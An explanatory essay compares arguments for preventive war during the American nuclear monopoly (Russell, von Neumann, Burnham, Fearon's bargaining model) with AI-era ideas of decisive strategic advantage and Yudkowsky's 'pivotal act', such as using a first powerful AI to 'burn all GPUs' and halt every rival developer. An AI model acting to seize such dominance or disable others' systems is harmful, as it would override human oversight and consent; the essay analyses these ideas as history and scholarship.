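# How arguments for decisive first action spread, from preventive nuclear war to advanced AI

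## Preventive war, nuclear monopoly and the AI ideas compared with them

A state starts a preventive war because it expects a rival to grow stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. The idea is ancient. Thucydides traced the Peloponnesian War to Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power. The idea took a new form in August 1945, when the United States became the only country with atomic bombs. Over the next decade a number of American and British intellectuals, officers and officials, among them the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, argued that the West should use this lead, before it ran out, to threaten or attack the Soviet Union, but no American government made that its policy.

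Writers on artificial intelligence have since made similar arguments. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Some of them think that whoever builds it first could dominate everyone else, or could stop everyone else from building a dangerous version. In both the nuclear and AI arguments, someone with a temporary lead concludes that waiting is more dangerous than acting. The nuclear case is over and its archives are partly open, so it offers some evidence on whether such arguments spread from writers to governments and what stops them.

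### Preventive war and preemptive attack

A preemptive attack is one that a state launches because it believes an enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967. In the three weeks before it, Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled a United Nations force and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a preventive war, because no Iraqi attack was imminent and the fear was that Iraq might later use weapons or pass them on. A preventive attack can fall well short of war, as when Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981.

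The choice of word matters because international law generally accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence and generally forbids a preventive one. Governments therefore have a reason to call preventive attacks preemptive, and President George W. Bush called the 2003 invasion of Iraq preemption. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), which a University of Maryland scholar wrote for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, defends some of this blurring on the grounds that a leader who thinks war is inevitable may see little difference between an attack expected tomorrow and one expected next decade.

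Even cases that look like clear preemption are less clear on closer examination. The philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, defends Israel's 1967 strike but thinks it unlikely that Egypt meant to start the war. An essay from the Carnegie Council argues that a government can rarely be sure whether enemy preparations are aggressive or a frightened response to rising tension. The American military's own definition set a very high standard, requiring "incontrovertible evidence" of an imminent attack. The Department of Defense's *Preemptive Attack Definition Removal* shows that the term left the military dictionary in August 2011. The distinction between preemption and prevention is still usable. Preemption means striking first in a war that seems to be starting anyway, while prevention means choosing a war now over one that might never come.

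### From Hiroshima to 1954

The nuclear monopoly was the four-year period when only the United States had atomic bombs. The term also covers any policy of preserving that monopoly. Most of the dates below come from *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, by the historian David Holloway.

- **August 1945.** The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. On 20 August Stalin signed the decree that turned a small Soviet atomic project into a crash programme.
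- **June 1946.** Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic work and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The negotiations failed.
- **29 August 1949.** The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, twenty months behind its own schedule but several years before the CIA thought probable.
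- **June 1950.** North Korea invaded South Korea. The United States intervened, and later that year so did China.
- **November 1952 and August 1953.** The United States tested a hydrogen device with a yield of 10 megatons. The Soviet Union followed nine months later with an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb, and tested a full one in November 1955.
- **1954.** American tests that spring included a device of 15 megatons, more than a thousand times the Hiroshima bomb. At the end of the year the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy, wrote a rejection of preventive war into its statement of basic policy.

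The argument for acting first survived the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, partly because the Soviet arsenal was still small. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November, or for a third until the end of December. NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950, warned that in four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise atomic attack on American territory. Those who had wanted to act before the first Soviet bomb could now argue for acting before the Soviets had enough bombs for such an attack.

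### The sum behind preventive war

A simple calculation shows the structure of the argument. Let C1 be the cost of war now, C2 the cost of war later, and q the chance that waiting leads to war. Waiting then has an expected cost of q times C2, and striking first looks better only when

C1 < q × C2.

Suppose that war now would do 10 units of harm and war later would do 40. Striking first then does less expected harm than waiting only if q, the chance of a later war, is above 10/40 = 0.25. If q is 0.1, waiting has an expected harm of 4, so striking first means accepting 10 units of harm to avoid 4. If q is 0.9, waiting has an expected harm of 36, and striking first looks much better. The weapons and the enemy are the same in both cases, which differ only in an estimate of q that nobody can check.

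Advocates of acting first therefore work on the inputs. "War is inevitable" pushes q towards 1. The other familiar claims lower the threshold that q has to pass:

| Claim | C1 | C2 | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Delay is ruinous | 10 | 200 | 0.05 |
| Victory now is cheap | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Both | 2 | 200 | 0.01 |

If both claims are accepted, a one-in-a-hundred chance of later war is enough for preventive war to break even. Opponents can adjust the same numbers to argue against it, and during the nuclear monopoly they had evidence for doing so. Holloway recounts that in May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Victory would still have required long ground campaigns, so C1 was not small.

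The calculation also assumes that a first strike ends the danger. If there is an even chance that the rival recovers and the whole problem returns, the strike removes only half of the expected later loss, and the threshold in the original example doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. When the later loss is human extinction, as it often is in arguments about AI, C2 has no obvious ceiling, and almost any q seems to justify almost any C1. This should make a reader suspicious, because an act that itself carried some risk of extinction would remove the ceiling from C1 as well.

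### What the sum leaves out

The calculation compares fighting now with waiting, but states can also bargain. The political scientist James Fearon put bargaining at the centre of the problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two parties must divide $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war costs the two sides cA and cB as shares of the stakes, both prefer any division that gives A between p − cA and p + cB to war. This holds as long as the stakes are divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

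Fearon argues that a coming shift in power does not by itself explain a war. The rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it should be willing to make concessions to avoid war. Bargaining may still fail because of a commitment problem, in which the rising state cannot bind itself to keep the agreement once it is strong, and no higher authority exists to enforce it.

Illustrative numbers show how this works in Fearon's model. Suppose the disputed good is worth 1 per period and both states discount each further period by a factor of 0.9, so that holding all of it forever is worth 10. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.8, and war reduces its payoff by 2, so attacking now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6. By the next period its chance of winning will have fallen to 0.3, and war will be worth only 1. The rival will then leave it just enough to make fighting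 pointless, which is 0.1 per period. Even if the rival concedes everything today, peace is worth only 1 now plus 0.9 for all later periods, or 1.9, so the declining state attacks. If its chance of winning were to fall only from 0.8 to 0.78, peace would be worth about 6.2 and it would wait. The danger therefore comes from large, sudden shifts in power. Fearon's general condition for a preventive attack is δp₂ − p₁ > cB(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of victory before and after the shift and δ is the discount factor.

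In this model the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack. The simple sum leaves this out, since with q at zero it would never recommend a strike. An American in 1946 could have expected no Soviet attack and still have dreaded bargaining over Europe with a nuclear-armed Stalin. The model also includes two ways to avoid war. A rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength, as international control of atomic energy would have done. A declining state would also have no need to fight now if it could credibly promise to fight later instead of giving way. One can read the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, which committed the United States to defend Western Europe, as an attempt to make such a promise.

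It is less certain how much history the mechanism explains. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but Fearon's own treatment of 1914 is more cautious. German leaders feared Russia's growth, which made them more willing to take risks. They also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so the preventive motive was probably combined with other causes. Powell (2006) later argued that preventive war and preemptive attack share one basic mechanism, which may partly explain why they are so hard to tell apart in practice.

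The calculation also leaves out moral limits. It treats the deaths a first strike would cause as one harm to weigh against others. Walzer rejects purely preventive attack because, he argues, soldiers who only might pose a danger one day are doing nothing that entitles anyone to attack them. But he would let a state strike before an attack is imminent if it faces a "sufficient threat", which requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk. Ordinary arms racing does not qualify unless it breaks a formal or tacit limit. By that standard, the Soviet bomb project alone did not justify war, and a rival's AI project would not either, though breaking an agreement on AI might strengthen the case for one. Whether such a standard restrains anyone depends on whether it is also a norm, a shared standard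 of proper conduct whose breach brings disapproval or punishment.

### The AI ideas

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the phrase into the debate about superintelligence, where the holder might be a state, a company or an AI system.

A pivotal act, a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI. People usually imagine it being carried out with the first powerful AI. The aim is to stop a technology, but an actor able to do that could probably dominate its rivals too.

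Neither idea is the same as preventive war. A decisive advantage might come from faster research alone, without any attack, and the states falling behind would then have the preventive motive. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies Fearon's analysis to this situation and finds a significant risk of what it calls "pre-emptive war" before one state reaches superintelligence. In this report's terms, that would mostly be preventive war, since the attacker would fear the rival's future power.

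Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also warn that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, could shift power very quickly. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. But advanced AI might instead help states monitor agreements and make binding commitments, they add, which would weaken the commitment problem. Fearon, whom they cite, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. If Fearon is right, the shift in power would be smaller than the racing states assume. Their third risk, that the state that wins the race might lose control of what it has built, has no close nuclear parallel. A state considering whether to move first would therefore also have to weigh the danger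 from its own weapon.

### Discussion, study and adoption

Much confusion about the nuclear period comes from failing to distinguish between discussing, studying and adopting an idea. People discuss an idea when they argue for it in speeches, articles, letters or meetings. Official planners study it when they work out what it would require and what would result. A government adopts it when someone with the authority to decide approves it as a guide to action, and orders, budgets and deployments normally follow.

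Officials can study an option without adopting it, as they did during the Korean War. The Pentagon and the State Department studied the use of atomic bombs in Korea several times and mostly found difficulties, such as the lack of good targets and the risk of a wider war. In Holloway's judgment, Truman never seriously considered using them. An example of adoption is Truman's endorsement in September 1948 of NSC 30, a National Security Council paper that required the United States to be ready to use atomic weapons promptly and to plan accordingly.

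The emergency plan "Offtackle", which the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, called for bombing the Soviet Union, but it assumed that the Soviet Union would attack first. A target list is therefore little evidence of a plan for preventive war unless we know who was expected to start the war. The Office of Net Assessment study maintains that the advocacy of preventive war against Stalin never got a serious hearing. That is right about whether the policy was adopted but understates how much it was studied, since military papers of the period did consider the option.

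Diffusion is a further claim that needs its own evidence. It means that an idea spread from one community to another because the second learned it from the first. This section concerns strategic communities, which are groups such as scientists, think-tank analysts, officers or officials who argue about, plan or decide on the use of force. An air force paper may repeat a philosopher's argument because of diffusion, or because the air force and the philosopher independently made the same calculation from the same numbers.

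## The case for attacking or threatening the Soviet Union first, 1945–1950

Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, spent much of the American nuclear monopoly arguing that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war. He wanted a world government and thought those years were the best chance of getting one. He argued this in magazines, lectures and private letters, so his views are well documented. The evidence about other supposed advocates is patchier. The best-known evidence about John von Neumann comes from one magazine article, and the physicist Leo Szilard was probably counted among them by mistake.

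### Russell's argument

Russell used "world government" to mean an international authority that alone held the most destructive weapons and had a single task, preventing war. Member states could keep any economic system, including socialism. In *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, the philosopher Blitz (2000) traces the idea to 1915, when Russell told a conference of pacifists that a central government able to enforce obedience was the most likely way to end war. Russell thought very few wars were worth fighting, but the war against Hitler was one of them. He had supported appeasement before 1939 and later decided he had been wrong. By 1945 he believed that Stalin had inherited Hitler's ambitions. In a 1946 article for the magazine *Polemic*, he argued that yielding to every Russian demand would only invite larger ones, until one became intolerable and war came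 anyway.

In 1947 he summarized the case in ten propositions in a pamphlet for the New Commonwealth, a movement for world government led by Winston Churchill. He argued that humanity could not long survive modern weapons if great wars continued, and that only a government with a monopoly of those weapons could prevent such wars. The first step was international control of atomic energy, which America had proposed and Russia had resisted. If many countries pressed Russia together, it might give way, and full world government could follow peacefully. If it did not, war would come sooner or later, and would do less damage if it came soon.

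Russell called this argument "as simple and as unescapable as a mathematical demonstration". But most of its conclusion depends on a forecast that failed diplomacy would certainly lead to war. In the calculation behind preventive war, that forecast means setting q, the chance that waiting leads to war, at 1.

Russell's policy was stronger than that forecast, however, because he was proposing an ultimatum, and an ultimatum might succeed without a shot. Let r be the chance that Moscow refuses. The ultimatum then has an expected cost of r times C1, the cost of war now, and it looks better than waiting when

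r × C1 < q × C2.

In the earlier example, war now does 10 units of harm, war later does 40, and the chance of a later war is one in ten. Attacking at once was a bad choice there, but an ultimatum would look better than waiting as long as the chance of refusal was below four in ten. Russell's argument therefore needed Soviet leaders to be likely to back down, which he called "highly probable" in January 1948, but it didn't need war to be inevitable.

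The inequality assumes that the Soviet Union would keep its promise and that making the threat would do no harm in itself. The American diplomat George Kennan gave a reason to doubt the second assumption in his 1947 article proposing "containment", the patient blocking of Soviet expansion. He warned that threats could put the Soviet government in a position where it could not yield without losing too much prestige, which would raise r. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, suspects that the ultimatum alone might have brought the Red Army into Western Europe.

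Russell also underestimated C1. Lackey gives the American stockpile as nine atomic bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and no more than fifty in 1948. These were too few even for an attack on seventy cities, which a committee of the Joint Chiefs later judged insufficient. The numbers were secret, so Russell could not have known them, but he could have recognized that he lacked this information. When someone at a meeting in November 1948 asked why he expected a quick victory, he replied, according to the printed record, that "some people who knew told him."

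### What he said, and to whom

Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, counts more than a dozen speeches and articles by Russell from 1945 to 1948 on war with Russia. The table lists the most important, along with two private letters and a later article.

| Date | Audience | What Russell said |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1945 | Letter to a friend, Gamel Brenan | Only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but he "should not dream of advocating" it |
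| 20 October 1945 | Readers of *Cavalcade*, a popular British magazine | The West should form a confederation. If Russia still refused to join after time to reflect, war would be justified |
| 28 November 1945 | House of Lords | Soviet leaders would accept international control if someone put the case convincingly |
| 3 December 1947 | Royal Empire Society | A Western alliance should tell Russia to join or face war. Russia would probably join |
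| 6 March 1948 | Readers of *The New Leader* | The West should make the threat. He had "no opinion" on whether Russia would comply |
| 5 May 1948 | Letter to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in California | War would be worthwhile even at a terrible price, and Russia would not yield without it |
| 20 November 1948 | A conference at Westminster School, London | If Soviet aggression continued, war before the Soviet bomb would be better than war after it |
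| 3 September 1949 | Readers of *The New Leader* | The West should insist on international control, to the point of war if necessary |

He published the last of these five days after the first Soviet atomic test, which the West had not yet heard about.

The *Cavalcade* article set four conditions for a justified war. The opposing state had to have refused to join the world government and be beyond peaceful persuasion, the war had to be winnable without complete exhaustion, the world government had to be democratic, and the purpose had to be a system that made future wars less likely. Russell thought a Soviet refusal would meet all four, and added that "a casus belli would not be difficult to find", meaning a pretext for war. These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that he was only bargaining. He later explained that he made his threats because the Soviets had rejected the Baruch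 Plan, but that cannot account for this article, which dates from October 1945, before anyone had proposed the plan.

But the same article also made a milder proposal, that the United States could keep its monopoly for the time being and protect any country that joined it and gave up making its own bombs. Perkins thinks this anticipated the North Atlantic Treaty. Russell thought the arrangement would be less effective than world government but more achievable, so from the beginning he had an alternative to both war and submission. He seldom gave it much weight in the next three years.

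Russell's May 1948 letter to Marseille is the harshest document in the record. In January he had written that a war might be too short to cause "utter ruin". He now told Marseille that war would leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", but that he would accept this because "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established". He had greatly raised his estimate of C1 without changing his conclusion. He added that he hoped he was wrong about Russia's refusal to yield.

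### Advocating war or threatening it

Critics have often written as if Russell simply wanted to bomb Moscow. Perkins answers them by separating positions that they had run together:

- **PWu:** the West ought to wage war on the Soviet Union, now or in the immediate future.
- **PWc:** the West ought to wage war unless the Soviets agree, under threat of war, to international controls.
- **PWc1:** PWc, with the belief that they will probably agree.
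- **PWc2:** PWc, with the belief that they will probably not agree.

Perkins concludes that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly supported threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it met certain demands, and believed it would comply. Russell began to doubt this in 1948, but he supported the threat without expecting compliance only once, in the letter to Marseille, and he never advocated an unconditional attack. Perkins thinks the belief about compliance matters morally, because someone who expects the threat to work does not expect it to cause a war.

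In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz argues that Russell's policy was a "conditional threat of war", not preventive war, because Russell made the threat to get an agreement that would prevent war. Blitz compares him to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession, rather than a prosecutor who asks for it after the verdict to get an execution.

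Perkins replied in *Russell and Preventive War* that the label hardly mattered, but that Blitz had made the policy sound too mild. Blitz's formula was that the West should threaten war if Russia rejected control, which suggests that Russia faced nothing worse than a threat. Russell meant that the West should fight if the threat failed.

Blitz and Perkins also disagree about an article Russell wrote for the magazine *Horizon* in April 1948, which ranked the outcomes he considered realistic. The best was an agreement to divide the world into two zones, followed by an early war ending in American victory, then a Russian victory, and last a draw. He thought the agreement unlikely and expected war. Blitz infers that Russell favoured threats whether or not he expected them to work. Perkins seems right that the article contains no ultimatum, only a call to build up Western strength so that Russia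 would be afraid to attack. But the ranking still shows how far Russell had moved, since the only outcome he preferred to an early American victory was an agreement he didn't expect.

Perkins has the better argument on the main question, though Blitz is right about Russell's aim. A war that followed a rejected ultimatum would have been preventive, because no Soviet attack was imminent, and Russell said the West should be ready to fight it. The chance of refusal, r, also explains why Perkins regards the Marseille letter as morally equivalent to a call for war. An ultimatum carries r times the expected harm of an immediate attack, which is a fifth if r is 0.2 and nine-tenths if r is 0.9.

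Lackey goes further, arguing that even in 1945 the condition made almost no difference, because Russell was demanding that the Soviet Union surrender its sovereignty. Perkins answers that Russell was asking it to give up only the right to arm and make war. That may be fair, but the Soviet Union had just lost more than twenty million people to an invasion and was holding Eastern Europe with its army, so its government would probably not have considered this a small demand.

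The Westminster School meeting shows how easily listeners could forget that Russell's argument was conditional. Someone in the audience asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war. Russell answered that "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in" there were three possibilities: war before Russia had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. Nigel Lawson, then a pupil at the school and later Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, remembered him recommending an American nuclear attack outright. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, pointed to the opening condition, and Lawson retorted that Russell had expected the Soviet policy to continue. The printed words support Griffin, but Lawson's memory is understandable given what Russell had written in *Horizon* seven months earlier.

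### The denials and the BBC interview

Newspapers reported the Westminster answer as a call for atomic war. Russell correctly wrote to *The Observer* that he had urged the democracies to be ready to use force, not to go to war immediately. In his Nobel lecture two years later, he joked that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks, evidently not including himself. In 1951 he told the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped threats might persuade the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he wrote to *The Nation*, an American weekly, that the story of his support for a preventive atomic war was "a Communist invention".

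A year later Marseille published the 1948 letter. On 4 March 1959 John Freeman asked Russell on the BBC whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," Russell replied. He explained that he had wanted to press the Soviet government to accept the Baruch Plan and had expected it to give way, but thought war might be necessary if it kept refusing. "You can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called," he said. Freeman asked whether he would have used atomic bombs on the Russians, and Russell said he would.

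When a listener pointed out the conflict with the 1953 letter, Russell said he had completely forgotten his earlier view. Perkins finds this hard to believe, because the 1953 letter referred to the 1951 letter, in which Russell had admitted making the threats. Perkins suspects that he wanted to draw attention away from the Marseille letter, which could have damaged him as a leader of the campaign against nuclear weapons. Blitz thinks that years of hostile questions wore him down until he accepted his critics' loose use of "advocate war". Either or both explanations could be true. In 1962 he again called it a "fiction" that he had advocated war against the Soviet Union, and his autobiography wrongly confines the episode to 1948. His later accounts are therefore unreliable, and his dated statements from 1945 to 1949 are much better evidence.

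### Einstein's open door

Albert Einstein also wanted a world government with its own armed force, and he too thought some wars were justified. But in *Atomic War or Peace* (1947) he proposed inviting the Russians to join, with no ultimatum or deadline, and going ahead without them if they declined. The founders would have to build the organisation with the aim of bringing Russia in later.

That November Einstein read an article by Russell and offered to reprint it through the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which he chaired, if Russell made some changes. Blitz found Einstein's marked copy in Russell's archive. Einstein thought the Baruch Plan sensible but understood why Moscow had refused it. The plan made immediate demands on the Soviet Union, while the United States would hand over its bombs when it judged the time suitable. Soviet leaders also feared that many Western inspectors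 would unsettle their country. Einstein objected most to a paragraph that he read as accusing Russia of planning a later war of aggression. He wrote that publishing it would increase the danger of a preventive war, an idea that "already haunts many people here".

Russell refused the changes and replied that the only hope of peace lay in "frightening Russia". He also corrected Einstein's reading of the disputed paragraph. He had meant that Russia expected to fight a defensive war, but he added that the West should do the same thing in either case. If Soviet leaders were arming because they feared attack, an ultimatum would confirm their fear, and Russell's comparison with Hitler would be much weaker. His policy would also fall well outside Walzer's test, which requires a manifest intent to injure.

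Blitz objects to Einstein's plan on the grounds that countries had accepted the League of Nations and the United Nations only after world wars, and were unlikely to give up far more sovereignty to a body that left out the most difficult member. This is a serious objection, because a world government without Russia would have looked to Moscow like an anti-Soviet alliance. Einstein saw this, since he told Russell that any such body should not be an "alliance". Still, if Einstein's plan had failed, it would have left a weak international organisation rather than the war that would have followed the failure of Russell's.

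### Von Neumann's "why not today"

The most quoted sentence in favour of preventive war comes from von Neumann, who helped design the implosion bomb and later advised the Air Force on missiles. Blair (1957) quoted it in *Passing of a Great Mind*, published in *Life* magazine on 25 February 1957, the month von Neumann died: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Von Neumann went on to say that if someone proposed five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock. Blair dated the remark to 1950 but named no listener, occasion or source.

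Later writers have made the evidence look stronger than it is, because several of their books depend on one magazine article. Blitz traces the quotation from William Poundstone's *Prisoner's Dilemma* to an earlier book by Steve Heims, and from there to Blair's obituary of von Neumann. Von Neumann could not correct the wording, and the obituary is full of polished anecdotes. In two of them he says that the question is not whether but when, once about war with the Russians and once about the hydrogen bomb. He may have liked the phrase, or friends may have tidied up his remarks as they retold them.

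On the other hand, Blair admired von Neumann and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing opinion for him. Blair also explained the view behind the joke, writing that after the defeat of the Axis, von Neumann urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets had their own. Von Neumann thought world government was inevitable and desirable, but impossible while Soviet Communism dominated half the globe. This is close to Russell's reasoning, though Blair mentions no offer that Moscow could accept to avoid the attack. Blitz makes the same point about the remark, which begins with "if" but contains no condition the Soviets could meet.

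The obituary is good evidence that people around von Neumann knew him as an advocate of preventive war, but weak evidence for his exact words or their date. If the date is right, he spoke after the first Soviet test and belongs with those who wanted to strike before the Soviet arsenal grew.

### Burnham, Urey and Szilard

James Burnham, a former Trotskyist who taught philosophy at New York University, made the argument more openly imperial in *The Struggle for the World* (1947). He agreed with Russell that civilisation could survive only with a single authority over atomic weapons, but he did not believe that governments would create one by consent. He thought only the United States or the Soviet Union could impose it, and he wanted an American empire to do so. He also maintained that the third world war had already begun, with a mutiny of Greek sailors at Alexandria in April 1944. On that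 view, the United States could not be guilty of starting a war, because anything it did next would be part of one already under way. But this only redefined war, and an American attack would still have brought fighting to millions of people who were at peace in 1947.

The scientists who campaigned for world government are harder to classify. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey was vice-chairman of Einstein's Emergency Committee, and Szilard was one of its trustees. Both feared a world with two nuclear powers. Support for world government does not by itself make someone an advocate of war, because that fear could lead either to Russell's ultimatum or to Einstein's proposal to leave membership open to the Soviet Union.

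Szilard's name may have joined the list of advocates through a misreading that later writers repeated. According to reviewers for H-Diplo, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars had thought. He included Szilard in *History and Strategy*. Lobel (2006) took the claim from Trachtenberg and named Szilard beside Russell and von Neumann in *Preventive War and the Lessons of History*. An online post about AI and conflict then repeated Lobel's claim. A researcher who had studied Szilard for decades objected, checked Trachtenberg's references and concluded that Trachtenberg had misread them.

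The main document is a letter that Szilard sent in 1944 to Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime science. Szilard predicted that there could be no peace if two powers had the bomb, unless an unbreakable political union joined them, so it would be necessary "rigidly to control all deposits, if necessary by force". He was writing about the raw material for bombs, when the Soviet Union was an ally and nobody had yet built an atomic bomb. Force could have meant ordinary troops at a mine. Szilard added that governments would probably not accept such controls unless someone had used atomic bombs in the current war, but this is a comment on public opinion, not a proposal to attack Russia. The post's writer agreed that the passage was too ambiguous and preferred to drop Szilard's name.

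Trachtenberg also relied on other people's recollections. These could be accurate, but Szilard's own later writing suggests otherwise. In an article he sent to the Attorney General in October 1947, Szilard (1947) blamed the worsening situation on two years without progress towards a settlement between Russia and America. He feared that within six months neither government would be able to control events. Russell, who was drawing up his ten propositions that year, would have agreed about the danger, but Szilard was asking for a settlement.

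### Where the advocates agreed

Russell, von Neumann and Burnham all believed that America's atomic monopoly would be short, that peace between two hostile nuclear powers could not last, and that only a single authority over atomic weapons would make the world safe. They were also confident that America would win a war. If coexistence was impossible, the monopoly was the last good opportunity to act, and if victory was likely, there was little reason to let it pass.

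Russell and von Neumann differed on whether Moscow would give way. Russell's public case depended on it until 1948, while von Neumann, as Blair quotes him, did not consider the possibility. Russell and Burnham differed on who should rule afterwards. Burnham wanted American supremacy, while Russell wanted an international authority. But Russell also said at Westminster School that the Western alliance would have to "impose itself upon the whole world" until education had made the world sane. In practice, that might have looked much like Burnham's empire for at least a few decades.

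Russell had promised a war in which only one side had atomic bombs. The first Soviet test made that impossible, and by the mid-1950s he was campaigning against the arms race on both sides. Von Neumann's remark, however, still made sense in 1950, when Navy Secretary Francis Matthews and Air Force general Orvil Anderson were arguing for war.

The belief that coexistence was impossible had the least evidence behind it. Kennan had already argued in 1947 that Soviet leaders believed history guaranteed them victory, so they had no need to hurry and could retreat when they met resistance. Blitz notes that Russell never answered Kennan publicly. The United States and the Soviet Union then avoided a direct war for more than forty years. This shows that war was not inevitable, but it is hard to judge from one outcome how likely war had been.

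## The case for decisive first action with advanced AI

Russell, von Neumann and Burnham had in mind a weapon that already existed and a country that already held it. Advocates of decisive action with AI have in mind a technology that nobody has finished building, and they disagree about who should act. The first developer with a powerful AI it can control would carry out Eliezer Yudkowsky's pivotal act. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to win a race against China. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to threaten sabotage against any rival that gets close to winning. These proposals conflict, because a state that threatened sabotage would be trying to prevent the victory Aschenbrenner hopes for, and would have just as much reason to stop a private developer.

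### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky set out his argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at nearly all mental work, will kill everyone. He thinks a powerful enough AGI with the wrong goals would do so, and that developers will get only one real attempt at making the goals right. But suppose one careful developer manages it. Yudkowsky argues in four steps that this would not be enough:

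1. One safe project does nothing about the others. GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to.
2. Voluntary restraint only buys time. If every large developer held back, weaker ones would get there later, unless progress in chips and software stopped completely all over the world.
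3. Weak measures will not stop the rest. An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to keep some other laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky is just as dismissive of persuasion, such as letting GPT-4 loose on Twitter with scientific arguments.
4. The first capable developer must therefore use its AI, while it has few competitors or none, to do something so large that nobody else can build a dangerous one. If a weak AI or unaided humans could manage this, they could do it today.

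In 2021 he put the period with only a few competitors at between three months and two years.

The first step is the most persuasive. Suppose each project has a 90 per cent chance of turning out safe, independently of the others. The chance that five followers are all safe is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With twenty followers it is about 0.12, and with fifty about 0.005. In the nuclear case q, the chance that waiting leads to disaster, was a forecast about Stalin. Here q rises towards 1 as the number of projects grows, even if nobody means harm. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because later projects might be much safer than the first if the careful developer shared its method, although Yudkowsky notes that the leaders of some large laboratories openly disdain talk of AGI safety.

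The fourth step is less well supported. Yudkowsky concludes that no weak pivotal act exists partly because people have looked for one and not found it, which is some evidence but not proof. He also assumes that a single project would have to act largely alone.

He would accept an AGI that completed a pivotal task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people, though he thinks anyone who got that far could probably do much better. Just under that limit, expected deaths could approach 4.5 billion, from a half chance of losing all eight billion people and a half chance of losing up to one billion. He expects eight billion deaths if nobody acts, so the inequality behind preventive war, C1 < q × C2, holds even with a C1 larger than anything Russell contemplated.

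### What "burn all GPUs" meant

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", or in other versions to melt them, using self-replicating nanomachines that would seek out the chips. He says he does not advocate this, though readers have often taken it for a plan, and he does not think anyone would want to use a powerful AGI this way. The nanomachines would have to work safely in the open world, which would make the AI behind them needlessly difficult to align with its makers' intentions.

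Yudkowsky uses the example to gauge how powerful an AI would have to be, calling it "a mild overestimate" of what a developer would need to do to stop everyone else. If someone offers a method for making AI safe, he asks whether it would work on an AI able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. Many methods fail this test because they suit only weaker systems. He also uses the example to show how far outside ordinary politics a sufficient act would be. He thinks every known pivotal act is too extreme for respectable debate, and has said he has a different one in mind, for which an AI would be easier to align but which would be equally unacceptable.

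So his denial applies only to the method. He still thinks somebody has to stop all other developers, with or without their consent. But he is not recruiting for this, and he has written that he cannot imagine any current laboratory or government knowingly going along with a deliberate pivotal act.

### Milder pivotal acts

The term "pivotal act" originally had a wider meaning. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes a definition from Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, which covers actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This definition does not require destroying anything, and several people have looked for gentler acts.

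One suggestion is to use AGI to build fast-running emulations of human brains. Thousands of copies of the best thinkers could then monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. Another suggestion is to have the AI do alignment research faster than humans can. Yudkowsky objected that this would be more dangerous than engineering nanomachines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. If he is right, a politically mild act can still be among the hardest to carry out safely.

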